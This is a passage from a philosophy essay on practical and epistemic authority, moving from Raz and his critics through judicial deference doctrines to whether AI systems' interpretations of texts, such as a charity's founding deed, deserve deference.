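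Darwall's best test case, which McBride (2011) describes in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, concerns saving for retirement. A man has good reasons of self-interest to save, and he would save best if he treated a financial expert's directives as orders instead of advice. He has no strong reason to make the choices himself, and nobody else depends on his savings. If he ignores the expert and loses money, he has been foolish, but he hasn't wronged her or anyone else. Darwall concludes that she has no authority over him, although she seems to pass Raz's test.

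Raz agreed in 2010 that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that she passes the test. The saver should believe her when she tells him which fund is best. Once he does, he knows as much about the choice as she does, so he gains nothing more by treating her instruction as binding. On this view, an instruction passes the test only if it does more than report an expert's opinion, for instance by coordinating people or setting an exact limit where the existing reasons leave a vague one.

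This reply protects the test but limits what it can explain. Raz had said that a pharmacologist's knowledge may exempt her from the government's authority on drug safety, which suggests that other people are subject to it because they lack that knowledge. If the government needs only to tell them which drugs are dangerous, its greater knowledge no longer explains why they must obey. The reply also assumes that the saver believes the expert. If he stubbornly doubts her, she still knows better and he would still do better by obeying, yet ignoring her seems no more of a wrong to her than before.

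### A conception of authority without blame

Star and Delmas defend Raz's test against Darwall by questioning whether authority must make disobedience morally blameworthy. One of Darwall's other examples is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may do well to treat the recording as binding, but Darwall thinks it plainly has no authority over him. Star and Delmas imagine instead that the owner hires a life coach to improve his discipline, and she tells him to get up at seven. If he stays in bed, we can criticise him for imprudence without blaming him morally, and they see no reason why the coach's authority should require more.

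They suspect that Darwall's examples seem convincing because people rarely know what is best for another adult. They think that if a teacher knew exactly what was best for her student, and he had good grounds for believing that she did, it would be natural to call her an authority over what he should do.

On their *minimalist conception*, which Star developed, practical authority is just the authority of directives that come from outside a person and bear on what she does. These directives need not be spoken, so another person's pain can be one, because it is a reason to help. Authority that includes a right to demand and blame is then only one kind of practical authority, and even the alarm clock may have authority in the broader sense.

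On this middle view, the saver ought to follow the financial expert, as Raz's test suggests, but he wrongs nobody if he doesn't, as Darwall says. The drawback is that "authority" no longer implies a right to obedience, which was the starting point of Raz's theory. Himma and Darwall never denied that people ought to listen to experts, so they could accept nearly all of this view and still ask where the duty to obey comes from.

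Star and Delmas also compare a hired coach with a stranger who has secretly gathered accurate information about someone's life and arrives with instructions. Many people would say that only the coach has authority. A defender of Darwall could explain this by the contract, while Raz could explain it by the client's well-founded trust. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the coach has both a contract and the client's trust. If the stranger had no contract but produced an excellent record that anyone could check, it would be sensible to follow his instructions, but he still couldn't complain if he were ignored. This favours Darwall. But the contract doesn't explain much either. A client who sleeps in still owes the coach her fee, but he doesn't owe her an apology for disobedience unless he promised to obey her.

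### Matters that people should decide for themselves

Under Raz's independence condition, doing better by following someone isn't enough to make that person an authority. On the matter in question, it must also be more important for the subject to act as the reasons require than to decide for herself.

The condition rests on the value of autonomy. Kirby explains that, for Raz, people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, points out that Raz applied the idea to careers and friendships in *The Morality of Freedom*. A ministry might predict better than a school leaver which job would suit her. If it assigned her to nursing, she might have a good career, but she would not have chosen it, and Raz thinks the ministry would have no authority to choose for her.

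The independence condition also answers one of Himma's objections. He supposes that right reason forbids all sex outside a Catholic marriage and argues that, under Raz's test, a reliable state could then make such sex a crime. The test alone does seem to allow this, but under the independence condition the state has no such authority if people should decide for themselves about their intimate lives.

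If the condition isn't met, a directive doesn't replace any of the subject's reasons, however reliable its author is. The school leaver may still treat the ministry's prediction as strong evidence about which job would suit her. Unlike an exception for clear mistakes, this limit applies even when she knows the ministry is right.

It is hard to say which matters fall under the condition. A single choice can be both technical and personal. A cancer specialist knows which drug is likeliest to shrink a tumour, but the patient should decide whether a few extra months are worth constant nausea. When she takes or refuses the drug, she settles both questions. The amount at stake also matters. A woman may reasonably manage her own budget if an adviser would save her £50 a year, but perhaps not if she would otherwise lose her house. She can estimate from past results how much the adviser would help,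 without redoing the adviser's work, but she then has to compare that benefit with the value of managing her own affairs. Raz conceded that such comparisons sometimes have no answer, and Star and Delmas find his statement of the condition "a little unclear".

Someone also has to decide which matters are private. A government can define them narrowly, and a citizen deciding for herself can call any law she dislikes an intrusion on her autonomy.

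The condition also doesn't explain every case. Raz used it to explain why a cookery teacher can't demand that a student follow her instructions, since making one's own decisions is part of living well. Darwall replied by imagining a student who cares only about cooking as well as possible. This student loses little by obeying, but Darwall still thinks the teacher has no right to demand obedience.

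### Deciding together

The independence condition protects decisions that people make alone. It gives less protection to a citizen who wants a vote on the tax rate, because she isn't asking to set her own rate. Himma illustrates the difference with two imaginary countries. In Coercia, officials make laws that require exactly what right reason requires, but they despise their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. In Consentia, the elected officials judge no better than anyone else, but they consult the citizens, who respect them and can remove them. Himma argues that Raz's test makes Coercia legitimate and cannot establish the legitimacy of Consentia, although Consentia seems to be the legitimate one.

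He judges Consentia too quickly, because its officials could pass Raz's test by coordinating citizens who need common rules. Coercia is the harder case for Raz. Its people do better by obeying, but its officials' contempt seems to deprive them of any right to rule.

Hershovitz offers an account of what such a country lacks. Citizens care how a government reaches its decisions, even good ones, whereas a patient doesn't care whether her doctor read the research or asked a colleague, so long as the treatment is right. People who take part in making the laws have some control over their own lives, and they are treated as equals on moral questions, where experts are much harder to identify than in medicine. Those with no voice may become resentful or resigned. Hershovitz concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right".

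He also thinks Raz's question, what gives some people the right to rule others, fits democracies badly. In an ideal democracy people bind themselves, as the members of a football team do when they choose a tournament to enter. But some members will have wanted a different tournament, and Hershovitz leaves open how far people who lose a vote have bound themselves. He accepts that a fair procedure that kept producing disasters could lose its claim to obedience, and that voters elect representatives partly because they want people with time to study the issues.

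Raz partly agrees. He writes that because participation is valuable in itself, it may justify "putting up with some shortfall in other dimensions of performance". But he holds that democracy's legitimacy depends on delivering sound decisions, whereas Hershovitz thinks most of its legitimacy comes from elsewhere.

Hershovitz objects to fitting democracy into Raz's test by counting a procedure's fairness among the reasons people already have. On that reading, a citizen would conform better to her reasons by obeying a fair vote, even if the result was poor. Hershovitz argues that a test that can absorb any rival theory in this way is empty. For a law on prescription drugs, he thinks the test should be whether people who follow the law make better decisions about drugs. He notes that Raz himself treats the choice of a career as an exception to the test, though Raz could have said that nobody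 conforms better to reason by letting the government choose.

### Where a duty to obey could come from

If these critics are right, people should give weight to an expert adviser's opinion when they deliberate, perhaps a great deal of weight. Someone who judges badly may even do best to stop deliberating once he has heard it. But he has no duty to obey unless something other than the adviser's expertise creates one.

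Consent may give someone the right to decide, although it isn't always enough on its own. In Himma's example, Tom promises to meet Mary at the library, she says she doesn't believe him, and he stays at home. Himma thinks Tom has broken no obligation, because Mary never accepted the promise. Himma also argues that if a person's duty to obey rests only on her continuing consent, she can end that duty whenever she likes. By contrast, the tenant who went to arbitration can't withdraw when she hears that she owes £600, because the landlord accepted her agreement and gave up his own right to decide. Few citizens have made any comparable agreement with their government.

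An office can give someone the power to issue directives whether or not she is the best judge. *The Nature of Authority* (Himma 2024) traces authority to a plausible claim of right, grounded in a system its subjects go along with. But *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right* (Himma 2026) discusses only authority in fact. Officials may count as authorities because people go along with the system. But people also go along with unjust systems, so an office creates a duty only if the system behind it deserves support. A fair procedure is one reason to think it does.

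Expertise remains a good reason for giving someone an office. The charity's trustees might vote to make the lawyer's reading of the deed final because she is so often right. The treasurer would then have a duty to pay when she approved a payment, but he would owe that duty to the trustees. They could take the power back even if they hadn't found anyone who reads deeds better.

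## Who holds authority when a text has to be interpreted

If a charity's trustees made a lawyer's reading of its founding deed final, two authorities would govern how the charity spends its money. The founders set limits on the spending, and the lawyer would decide what those limits mean. The founders' authority comes from having given the money, while the lawyer's would come only from the trustees. A treasurer might accept one authority and reject the other. For example, he might agree that the founders were entitled to limit the grants but think that he reads their deed as well as any lawyer.

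The founders and the lawyer also have different tasks. On Raz's dependence thesis, the founders should have considered what schools need and what the charity could afford. The lawyer should consider the deed. It already binds the treasurer before the lawyer rules, so it is one of the dependent reasons the ruling must reflect. Even if the founders made a mistake in choosing the word "equipment", the lawyer would be wrong to read it as a better word.

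### What a text must settle by itself

Raz holds that a directive can have authority only if its subjects can identify it "without relying on reasons or considerations on which [the] directive purports to adjudicate" (quoted in *Authorities that Perform a "Partial Service"*, a 2007 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports). He imagines telling the parties to a dispute only that their arbitrator has made the one correct decision. If the landlord and tenant heard only this about the boiler, they would have to work out who ought to pay, which is the question the arbitrator was supposed to settle, before they could know what he had ordered.

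That wording covers only whether an authority issued the directive. Smith (2012), in *Must the Law Be Capable of Possessing Authority?*, notes that Raz elsewhere extends the condition to the directive's content, and thinks Raz needs to. A tenant with a signed ruling that she must "pay a fair share" knows that the arbitrator issued it, but the ruling can't replace her own view of what is fair.

The charity's deed may meet this condition for some purchases and not for others. To decide whether the deed covers the software licence, the treasurer could find out how people used the word "equipment" when the founders signed, or whether the founders listed computers elsewhere in the deed. He would then learn what the founders decided without judging for himself what schools need. But if he can apply the word only by asking what would be best for schools, the deed has settled less than it seemed.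 It may still rule out a holiday for the teachers, but it leaves him to choose between microscopes and software on the merits.

The lawyer argued that the founders meant to supply what pupils need for their lessons. She was reporting their decision if she learned this from their letters, but adding one of her own if she assumed it because it is a sensible aim for a charity. Even if the purpose comes from the letters, someone must still judge what pupils need. As Smith explains, Raz thinks we can know that a person wants others to act morally without knowing what morality requires. Similarly, the treasurer can know that the founders wanted to meet pupils' needs without knowing whether a licence meets them.

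### Directives that settle part of a question

In the 2007 post, the legal philosophers Brian Leiter and Mark Greenberg argue that Raz's condition is too strict. Suppose ten reasons bear on a decision, and an authority correctly tells people to act on two of them and ignore the other eight. People still have to weigh those two reasons to learn what to do. But if the other eight would have misled them, they will decide better with the directive than without it. The directive has then performed a "partial service" and seems to pass the normal justification thesis.

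The founders might have done this by telling the treasurer to choose between schools based only on the pupils' poverty and the cost of the grant. He could then ignore a school's reputation and its ties to the trustees, but he would have to weigh poverty against cost himself.

Michael Steven Green replies in the comments that Raz always expected directives to exclude only some reasons. If so, the founders have replaced the treasurer's judgement about reputation and friendship, but not about poverty and cost. Green's reply seems right, and it limits what the objection proves. A directive can be useful without settling the whole question, but it has no preemptive authority over the part it leaves open.

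Someone else may have authority over the part left open. The legal philosopher John Gardner argues that where a law refers to a consideration such as fairness, an official's ruling on what is fair determines what is lawful. If fairness itself determined what is lawful, her ruling would stand only when she was right, and she would have no authority on that question. A commenter replies that she would still have authority over everything else. Gardner accepts this but thinks it irrelevant, because the dispute is about who settles the considerations left open.

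Leiter and Greenberg meant to challenge a larger argument of Raz's. *Exclusive legal positivists* like Raz hold that what the law is depends only on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted. *Inclusive* or "soft" positivists think that a legal system can also make moral merit a test of whether a rule is law. Raz argues that law necessarily claims authority, so it must be capable of having it. He argues that law could not have authority if people had to reason morally to find out what the law was.

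Smith denies that whatever claims authority must be capable of having it. Raz thinks that officials who claimed authority for something incapable of having it would have to be insincere or confused, and he doubts that they could be systematically insincere or confused. Smith replies that people often use a concept competently while holding mistaken beliefs about it. For example, someone may define a bachelor as an unmarried man yet correctly decline to call the Pope a bachelor. Even legal philosophers disagree about the normal justification and preemption theses, so judges could easily claim authority without knowing what it requires.

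This is a strong objection to Raz's theory of law, but it doesn't refute the identification condition as a test of authority. If Smith is right, a rule that people can apply only by reasoning about its merits may still be law, but it can't relieve them of that reasoning. Some inclusive positivists answer that the moral test may concern different matters from the rule. For example, a court might refuse to enforce a deed that excluded pupils of one race, and the treasurer could check for that without asking whether schools need software. Smith thinks this answer gives them only part of what they want.

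### Hoadly's remark

When a text leaves a question open, whoever answers it has some of the power that the text's author seemed to have. Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, said in *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon he preached before George I in March 1717, that anyone with "absolute" authority to interpret a law, rather than its original author, is "truly the Law-giver".

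Hoadly criticized clergymen who claimed to settle what Christians must believe. He argued that if Christians had to accept these men's interpretations, the church would be the clergy's kingdom and no longer Christ's. The clergy would be kings "whether They happen to agree with Him, or to differ from Him", because people would have to obey their reading of scripture, right or wrong.

Legal writers tend to repeat the remark without the limit Hoadly placed on it in the next paragraph. He accepted that human societies must sometimes let people other than the legislators interpret laws. He thought this did little harm because the legislators can see what is happening and take back the power to interpret, so they remain the real lawgivers. But Christ, in Hoadly's view, had not stepped in to correct anyone since he first gave his law, so an interpreter with absolute authority over it would have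 nobody above him.

On this view, an interpreter's power depends on whether anyone can correct her. The founders of an old charity are dead, so, like Hoadly's absent king, they cannot correct the lawyer who interprets what they wrote. But the trustees can withdraw her power and a court can overrule her, so her authority is not absolute in Hoadly's sense.

Hoadly was right about power, but even an interpreter whom nobody can correct is bound by the text in a way that a lawgiver is not. If she rules that "equipment" includes teachers' salaries, people can say that she has misread the deed. Nobody could have said that of the founders if they had written "equipment and salaries".

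### Why a mistaken interpretation might bind

In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), a case that arose from Arkansas's resistance to school desegregation, the US Supreme Court asserted that its interpretations of the Constitution bind all other officials. By the 1990s most scholars who wrote about this claim rejected it, according to Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*. Thomas Jefferson, Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt had held views similar to those of these scholars. Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer defended the Court's claim to be the final interpreter in a 1997 article, *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation*.

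1. People disagree about what ought to be done, and one of law's main functions is to settle such disagreements so that they can act together.
2. Law can do this only if people follow it even when they think it mistaken. The same is true of a constitution.
3. People also disagree about what the constitution means. If everyone acts on their own reading, the settlement comes undone.
4. So officials should follow an authoritative interpretation even when they think it mistaken.

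In *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000), Alexander and Schauer add that obeying a reading of the constitution one thinks wrong should be easier to accept than obeying a constitution one thinks immoral. Someone who obeys a constitution she thinks immoral has already put settlement ahead of her moral judgement. If she then obeys a reading she thinks wrong, she gives up only her judgement about what a document means.

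Their final interpreter need not read better than anyone else. If the treasurer reads deeds better than the lawyer, he has no reason to follow her as an expert. But if he and the trustees have argued over every grant for a year while the schools wait, they may all do better to accept her rulings than to keep arguing. Like Raz's argument from coordination, the case for settlement covers only matters on which people need a common answer, such as grants from a single fund. Hoadly thought religious belief was not such a matter, since each Christian would answer to Christ alone.

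The argument supports having *some* final interpreter, but it doesn't show that courts should have the role. Alexander and Schauer thought the Supreme Court was best equipped to provide settlement. They also conceded that a bad enough settlement might be worse than none, and by 2000 they had withdrawn their claim that their position did not depend on empirical facts. The argument depends partly on how often the Court errs, how much harm its errors do, and whether its rulings end disputes.

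Critics of Alexander and Schauer replied that neither the text of the Constitution nor its history makes the Supreme Court the final interpreter. Alexander and Schauer granted this for the sake of argument but denied that it mattered. Even if the framers had written that the Court's interpretations bind everyone, somebody would have to interpret that sentence, and the sentence could not establish whose interpretation of it was final. In principle, readers could take the word "two" to mean three. Alexander and Schauer admitted that this is mostly a logical point, but courts have occasionally done something like it. The Eleventh Amendment restricts suits against a state by citizens of "another State", and the Supreme Court has read it to cover a state's own citizens as well.

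Alexander and Schauer conclude that an interpreter's authority, like the Constitution's own, depends on people accepting it now. This answers the historical objection, but many officials and scholars did not accept the Court's claim to that authority. Alexander and Schauer's argument gives those people a reason to start accepting the claim but doesn't show that they were already bound by it.

They also did not think the duty was absolute. Alexander writes that rejecting the Court's interpretation is always a wrong, but that following it may sometimes be a greater one, as it may have been for Lincoln after *Dred Scott*. In another work from 2000, however, they wrote that lower courts and other officials should give the Court's interpretation the same force as the Constitution itself. The two positions are compatible if the interpretation replaces an official's own view of what the Constitution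 means but not her other reasons for acting. A president who thought the Court had misread a clause would have to set that opinion aside, but could still weigh the injustice of obeying. Raz would describe this as preemptive authority with a limited scope.

### Courts and government agencies

American courts face a more everyday question about an interpreter's authority when someone challenges a government agency's reading of a federal statute it administers. The judge has to decide how much that reading should count against her own.

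In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a claim by seven workers at a meat-packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, who wanted overtime pay for nights spent on call. Besides their day jobs, they had agreed to spend three or four nights a week in or near the company's fire hall, where they could sleep or play pool unless an alarm sounded. The Administrator, the official who enforced the wages law, thought that time spent sleeping or eating should not count as work but that the other hours on call should.

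The Court said that such opinions were "not controlling upon the courts by reason of their authority", but that judges could properly turn to them for guidance. Their weight would depend on how thorough and consistent the Administrator had been, how good his reasoning was, and whatever else gave his view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The Court sent the case back because the trial judge had wrongly assumed that waiting could not be work, but it did not adopt the Administrator's answer.

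Although *Skidmore* uses the word "persuade", it mostly describes source-based weight, not persuasive authority in the strict sense. The quality of the argument is one of several things that can add to that weight. The Court gave the Administrator's view weight partly because he held an official post, had specialised experience and could investigate more widely than a judge. The same argument in an anonymous pamphlet would have had none of these advantages. The Court also wanted public enforcement and private lawsuits to follow the same standards unless there were very good reasons for a difference, which is a reason to follow the Administrator even where his argument is no better than its rival.

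Forty years later, in *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court went much further. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat all the polluting devices in a plant as though they sat under one "bubble", and the Court had to decide whether a whole plant could be a "stationary source" under the Clean Air Act. It set out a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and if it had, she applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, she had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was "permissible", even if she would have read the statute differently.

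The Court abandoned this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which arose from a regulation that made fishing boat owners pay for onboard monitors. The majority relied on a 1946 statute that directs reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". It held that ambiguity alone does not show that Congress wanted an agency to choose the meaning, since many ambiguities are accidental. The majority kept *Skidmore* and wrote that, in the older practice, the government's views could "inform the judgment of the Judiciary, but did not supersede it". This is very close to the difference between weighing a view and letting it replace one's own.

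Suppose a tax law exempts "equipment for schools". The tax agency reads this phrase to exclude software licences, but a judge thinks it includes them. The rules for resolving such disagreements differ on when the agency's reading prevails.

| Rule | When the judge accepts the agency's reading | Nearest kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Strict persuasion | Its argument convinces her, whoever made it | Persuasive |
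| *Skidmore*, and *Loper Bright* in ordinary cases | Its argument, experience and consistency together change her mind | Source-based weight |
| *Chevron* | "Equipment" is ambiguous and the reading is permissible, even if she prefers her own | Preemptive, within limits |
| *Loper Bright*, where Congress let the agency define "equipment" | The agency stayed within that power and gave proper reasons | Preemptive, within limits |

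*Chevron* fits its place in the table imperfectly, because the judge had to interpret the statute before she could defer. Raz's soldier can obey without considering whether the army needs the van, but a judge applying *Chevron* had to study the text closely enough to decide whether it was clear, and by then she usually had her own view of what it meant. She was also deciding how far the agency's authority reached by judging the same question on which she might have to defer. In *Loper Bright* the Court complained that nobody had defined ambiguity, so how often a judge deferred depended on how readily she found statutes ambiguous. In this respect *Chevron* resembled Perry's threshold, under which a judge defers until she is confident enough that the other body is wrong.

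The last row shows that *Loper Bright* did not end preemptive authority either. Congress sometimes gives an agency power to define a term, or uses a word such as "reasonable" that leaves the agency room to choose. The judge decides what limits Congress set and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them, but she doesn't substitute her own choice for the agency's. The agency has this authority because Congress gave it the decision, regardless of how well it reads statutes.

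Much of the disagreement between the majority and Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, concerns what is left to decide when a statute is unclear. Kagan defended the presumption that Congress intends agencies to fill the gaps in such statutes. The majority held that every statute has a single best meaning, and said of any interpretation that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible". If so, an agency that prevails with a second-best reading has changed the law. But if Lamond is right that the law leaves some disputes open, the judge in those cases has no best reading to find. She has to choose, as the agency would, and her skill in reading statutes gives her no special claim to make that choice.

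The majority also rejected the argument that deference to agencies keeps the law uniform, because it saw little value in a uniform reading that is wrong. Alexander and Schauer saw considerable value in having a settled reading, even a wrong one. But the Court was deciding which body should have the last word on a statute, and its own readings still bind every lower court, even when they are wrong. The majority added that Congress can revise a statute if it dislikes how judges have read it. This safeguard, which is Hoadly's, is much weaker for the Constitution, which is far harder to amend. The Court also left in place its earlier decisions that particular agency actions were lawful, including its approval of the "bubble" rule, although it had reached them by a method it now considered mistaken.

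## How much authority an AI system's interpretations should have

The trustees could also give the lawyer's work to an AI system. They might upload the founding deed, the founders' letters and the minutes of old meetings to a language model and ask which grants the deed allows. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, describes such systems as guides that help millions of people interpret the world and that increasingly act for users who give them little input.

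### Obeying, advising and acting

The trustees are the system's *principal*, the organisation it acts for and whose instructions it follows. If they tell it to approve only things that schools would own, it should reject the software licence, even if its reading of the deed favours the school. The trustees have this practical authority because of their office, so they keep it even if the system reads deeds better than they do.

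The system may also tell the treasurer that a licence counts as equipment and leave the decision to pay to him. Its interpretation is then advice, which can still be useful even though the system must obey the trustees, because an obedient assistant may be the best interpreter in the office. The treasurer can treat the advice as decisive, give it some weight, or consider only the argument for it, as with the lawyer's opinion.

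The system may instead read the deed and pay the school itself overnight, along with ninety other grants. Nobody has chosen to defer to it, and the trustees may even have resolved that its readings should count only as far as its arguments convince them. But if nobody sees an argument before the money is paid, the system's reading has still replaced the trustees' judgement.

Human assistants have some of this power too, because no instruction covers every case. A secretary told to order more paper has to decide what size to buy. An AI system can make far more of these decisions before anyone notices a mistake. Hoadly thought legislators remain the real lawgivers if they can correct their interpreters. By that test, the trustees stay in charge only if they can find out what the system did and reverse it.

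### Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority

Philosophers have mostly discussed AI systems as advisers. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald starts from the standard view that an epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice. Knowledge requires beliefs, and language models arguably have none. Yet people deal with them much as they deal with experts. For example, when two systems disagree, a user may have to choose between them without being able to judge the question herself.

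Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reports that Hauswald sees three ways to respond: deny that the models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. He chooses the third. On his account, a user defers to a model when she takes its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to believe what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected with the truth.

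One of Mizrahi's two arguments against calling the models authorities is that they are "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech whose author doesn't care whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that such outputs deserve no epistemic respect. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in the title why there shouldn't be *reliable* bullshit machines. Something can be reliable without caring about the truth, as a weather vane is when it shows the wind's direction.

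Mizrahi's other argument is that language models can't take responsibility for their outputs. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) similarly argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong as a claim about evidence, because a sailor can rely on a weather vane without anyone accepting responsibility for it. It is more plausible for decisions that someone may have to answer for. The treasurer can't refer a complaint to a language model as he can to the trustees, because someone would have to accept responsibility for the model's reading before it could work as a ruling.

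Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition includes too much. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so the definition would make them an epistemic authority. Hauswald could add that an authority must answer questions, but then reliability would no longer be enough. Bell would rather leave the definition alone and reason about AI systems *as if* they were human informants, except where a difference matters. The treasurer could compare two systems by their records and likely biases, as he would compare two lawyers. But he would also have to consider that someone might hack an AI system, a danger with no close human parallel.

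Other critics think an authority needs more than accuracy. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. They think a person who properly uses a system can form a "hybrid" with it that can be both an expert and an authority. They allow the systems themselves only "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice about the article from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

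Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz in locating doctors' authority in their shared method rather than in the individual doctor. Medicine tries to find out why a treatment works, whereas medical AI finds correlations. They consider the objection that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works, and reply that medicine at least keeps trying to fill such gaps. Their argument suggests that legal interpretations should also be judged by how they were reached. A lawyer's reading carries weight partly because she reached it by a method that other lawyers can check. A language model can write out the same steps, but they are worth much less if the model didn't use them to reach its answer.

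In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend comparing AI with experts, but only to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, not that it is an expert. They add that the same thing could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Resolving this dispute wouldn't settle what the treasurer should do with a reading. Kerasidou and Kerasidou list Hauswald himself among the philosophers who think preemption is never justified, so someone can call a language model an authority and still insist on weighing its outputs. Someone who regards the model as a mere instrument can let it replace his own judgement, as a walker does with a compass.

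### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange asks how users should respond to an AI system that qualifies as an authority. Under *AI Preemptionism*, a user replaces her own reasons with the system's output. The track-record argument supports this view, and Lange thinks it looks especially attractive for AI because some specialised systems are very accurate, don't tire, and face no social or economic pressure.

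He rejects the view because he thinks AI strengthens three familiar objections to preemption. Experts sometimes overlook reasons that a layperson has, and a user who knows how often a system is right may wrongly assume that its output already accounts for hers. People can also become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. AI systems can make this harder to notice because they influence what people see, and because they don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that a struggling expert might. Lastly, a user who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is left with no reasons.

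The objections about hesitation and missing reasons apply better to a program that classifies X-rays than to a language model, whose answers can include doubts and, on request, reasons. But those doubts are useful only if they appear more often when the answers are wrong. The objection about overlooked reasons applies to both systems. If the treasurer forgot to upload the minutes of a founders' meeting, the system's excellent record on other questions doesn't show that it took those minutes into account.

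Lange proposes instead that a system's output should contribute to the user's reasons without replacing them. Under his rule, the user defers to the system unless the subject is untested, the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has reasons of her own that the system may have missed.

Suppose that a system interprets deeds correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its interpretation is that the deed doesn't cover the licence. It has read everything the treasurer has read, and there is no bias or second authority involved. The treasurer is usually a worse reader, but he is 95 per cent sure that the licence is covered, and he is normally right when he feels that sure. If their errors are independent, the odds are 19 to 9 in his favour. If he weighs the two views, he should therefore be about 68 per cent confident that the licence is covered,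 and pay, whereas under Lange's rule he should defer to the system.

Lange could reply that the treasurer is a comparably reliable authority on this question, so his disagreement is a reason to hold back. But to use the rule this way, the treasurer would have to compare his confidence with the system's reliability every time they disagreed, which is weighing. If he may not make that comparison, the rule is preemption with four exceptions. Lange's explanation that users should integrate a system's outputs with their own reasoning supports reading the rule as weighing, while the word "otherwise" supports reading it as preemption.

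The choice between these readings affects one of the advantages Lange claims. He hopes his account will keep professionals from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert to signs that the system is wrong. A treasurer who defers by default gets little practice at reading deeds, and after a few years he may not recognise a reason the system missed. He could avoid this by answering a sample of the questions himself before looking at the system's answers.

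Lange concludes that few current systems qualify for deference. A system would need sustained accuracy on its subject and ongoing checks, and its users would need a way to notice when one of the four conditions holds. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. A very capable general-purpose language model may still not qualify if nobody has tested it on deeds.

### What judges have asked language models

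Some American judges have already consulted language models about the meaning of words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the dispute was over whether a landscaper's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline in a customer's garden. The federal appeals court decided the case for a different reason, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately that he had asked ChatGPT and another chatbot whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping, and that both had responded that it could be. He argued that the models may reflect how ordinary people use words because developers train them on huge amounts of everyday writing. He wanted judges to consider the models' answers alongside dictionaries rather than apply those answers mechanically.

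Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the same court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Dictionaries define each word but not the phrase. Newsom asked three models for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but he found a common core. He again agreed with his colleagues on other grounds and offered the experiment as support.

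Newsom was giving the models source-based weight. He had asked them for a meaning, not an argument, so their answers could count only because of where they came from. Whether he should have given them that weight also depends on what he asked. A program built from a vast amount of usage may be good evidence of how people use the word "landscaping", but whether an insurer has to pay is a question for a judge, and a model that answers it is offering a ruling. Someone who asks a model "Is this trampoline landscaping?" comes close to asking for both evidence of usage and a ruling.

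Models' answers can depend heavily on how someone phrases the question. Jonathan Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, found that models' interpretations changed with the phrasing of the question, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer. Purushothama and colleagues (2025), in *Not Ready for the Bench*, found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that models' judgements matched people's only weakly to moderately.

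Both studies used models older than today's best, so newer ones may do better. The results are compatible with Posner and Saran's finding that GPT-4o followed precedent very consistently, because a model may apply a settled rule the same way every time but give inconsistent answers about a word that no rule defines. The treasurer can check for this by asking whether the deed covers a licence and then, in a separate conversation, whether it *excludes* one. If the system answers yes to both, it has contradicted itself and he has learned nothing about the deed.

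### Whether the author can still be asked

Newsom was interpreting an insurance policy and a sentencing rule. Most instructions people give AI systems are a few minutes old, and the person who wrote them is still available. If the treasurer tells a system to "pay this week's school invoices" and it's unclear whether he means those that arrived this week or those due this week, he can usually say which he meant.

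His answer carries more force than a lawyer's opinion about the same words. He remembers what he had in mind, which is better evidence of his meaning than anything in the sentence itself. Even if he misremembers, he can change the instruction. A system that had guessed right on every earlier occasion should still not overrule him, so comparing success rates, like the lawyer's 90 and the treasurer's 70, is irrelevant here.

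Authors don't always have an answer to report. The treasurer may never have thought about an invoice from a school that closed last month. The system's guess at what he would want is useful in that case, but he can still decide for himself. On personal matters, he may be entitled to do so even if he decides badly, as Raz's independence condition allows. His power to revise his words also has limits. Once he has sent a school a letter promising "equipment", the school may have relied on the word's ordinary meaning, and he can't escape the promise by saying he meant only desks.

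The founders are dead, so nobody can ask them what they meant by the founding deed, but an AI system may have read all four hundred of their letters when the treasurer has read ten. Hundreds of legislators may have voted for a statute with different cases in mind, so no single person's memory could settle what it means. An AI system's reading therefore has most to offer on texts that are old or have many authors.

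An AI system's accuracy is hardest to measure when it interprets old texts. Researchers can test how well a system understands new instructions by asking the people who wrote them. For an old deed, they can only compare the system's answers with what courts or trustees decided, and those decisions may have been wrong.

### Four grants of authority

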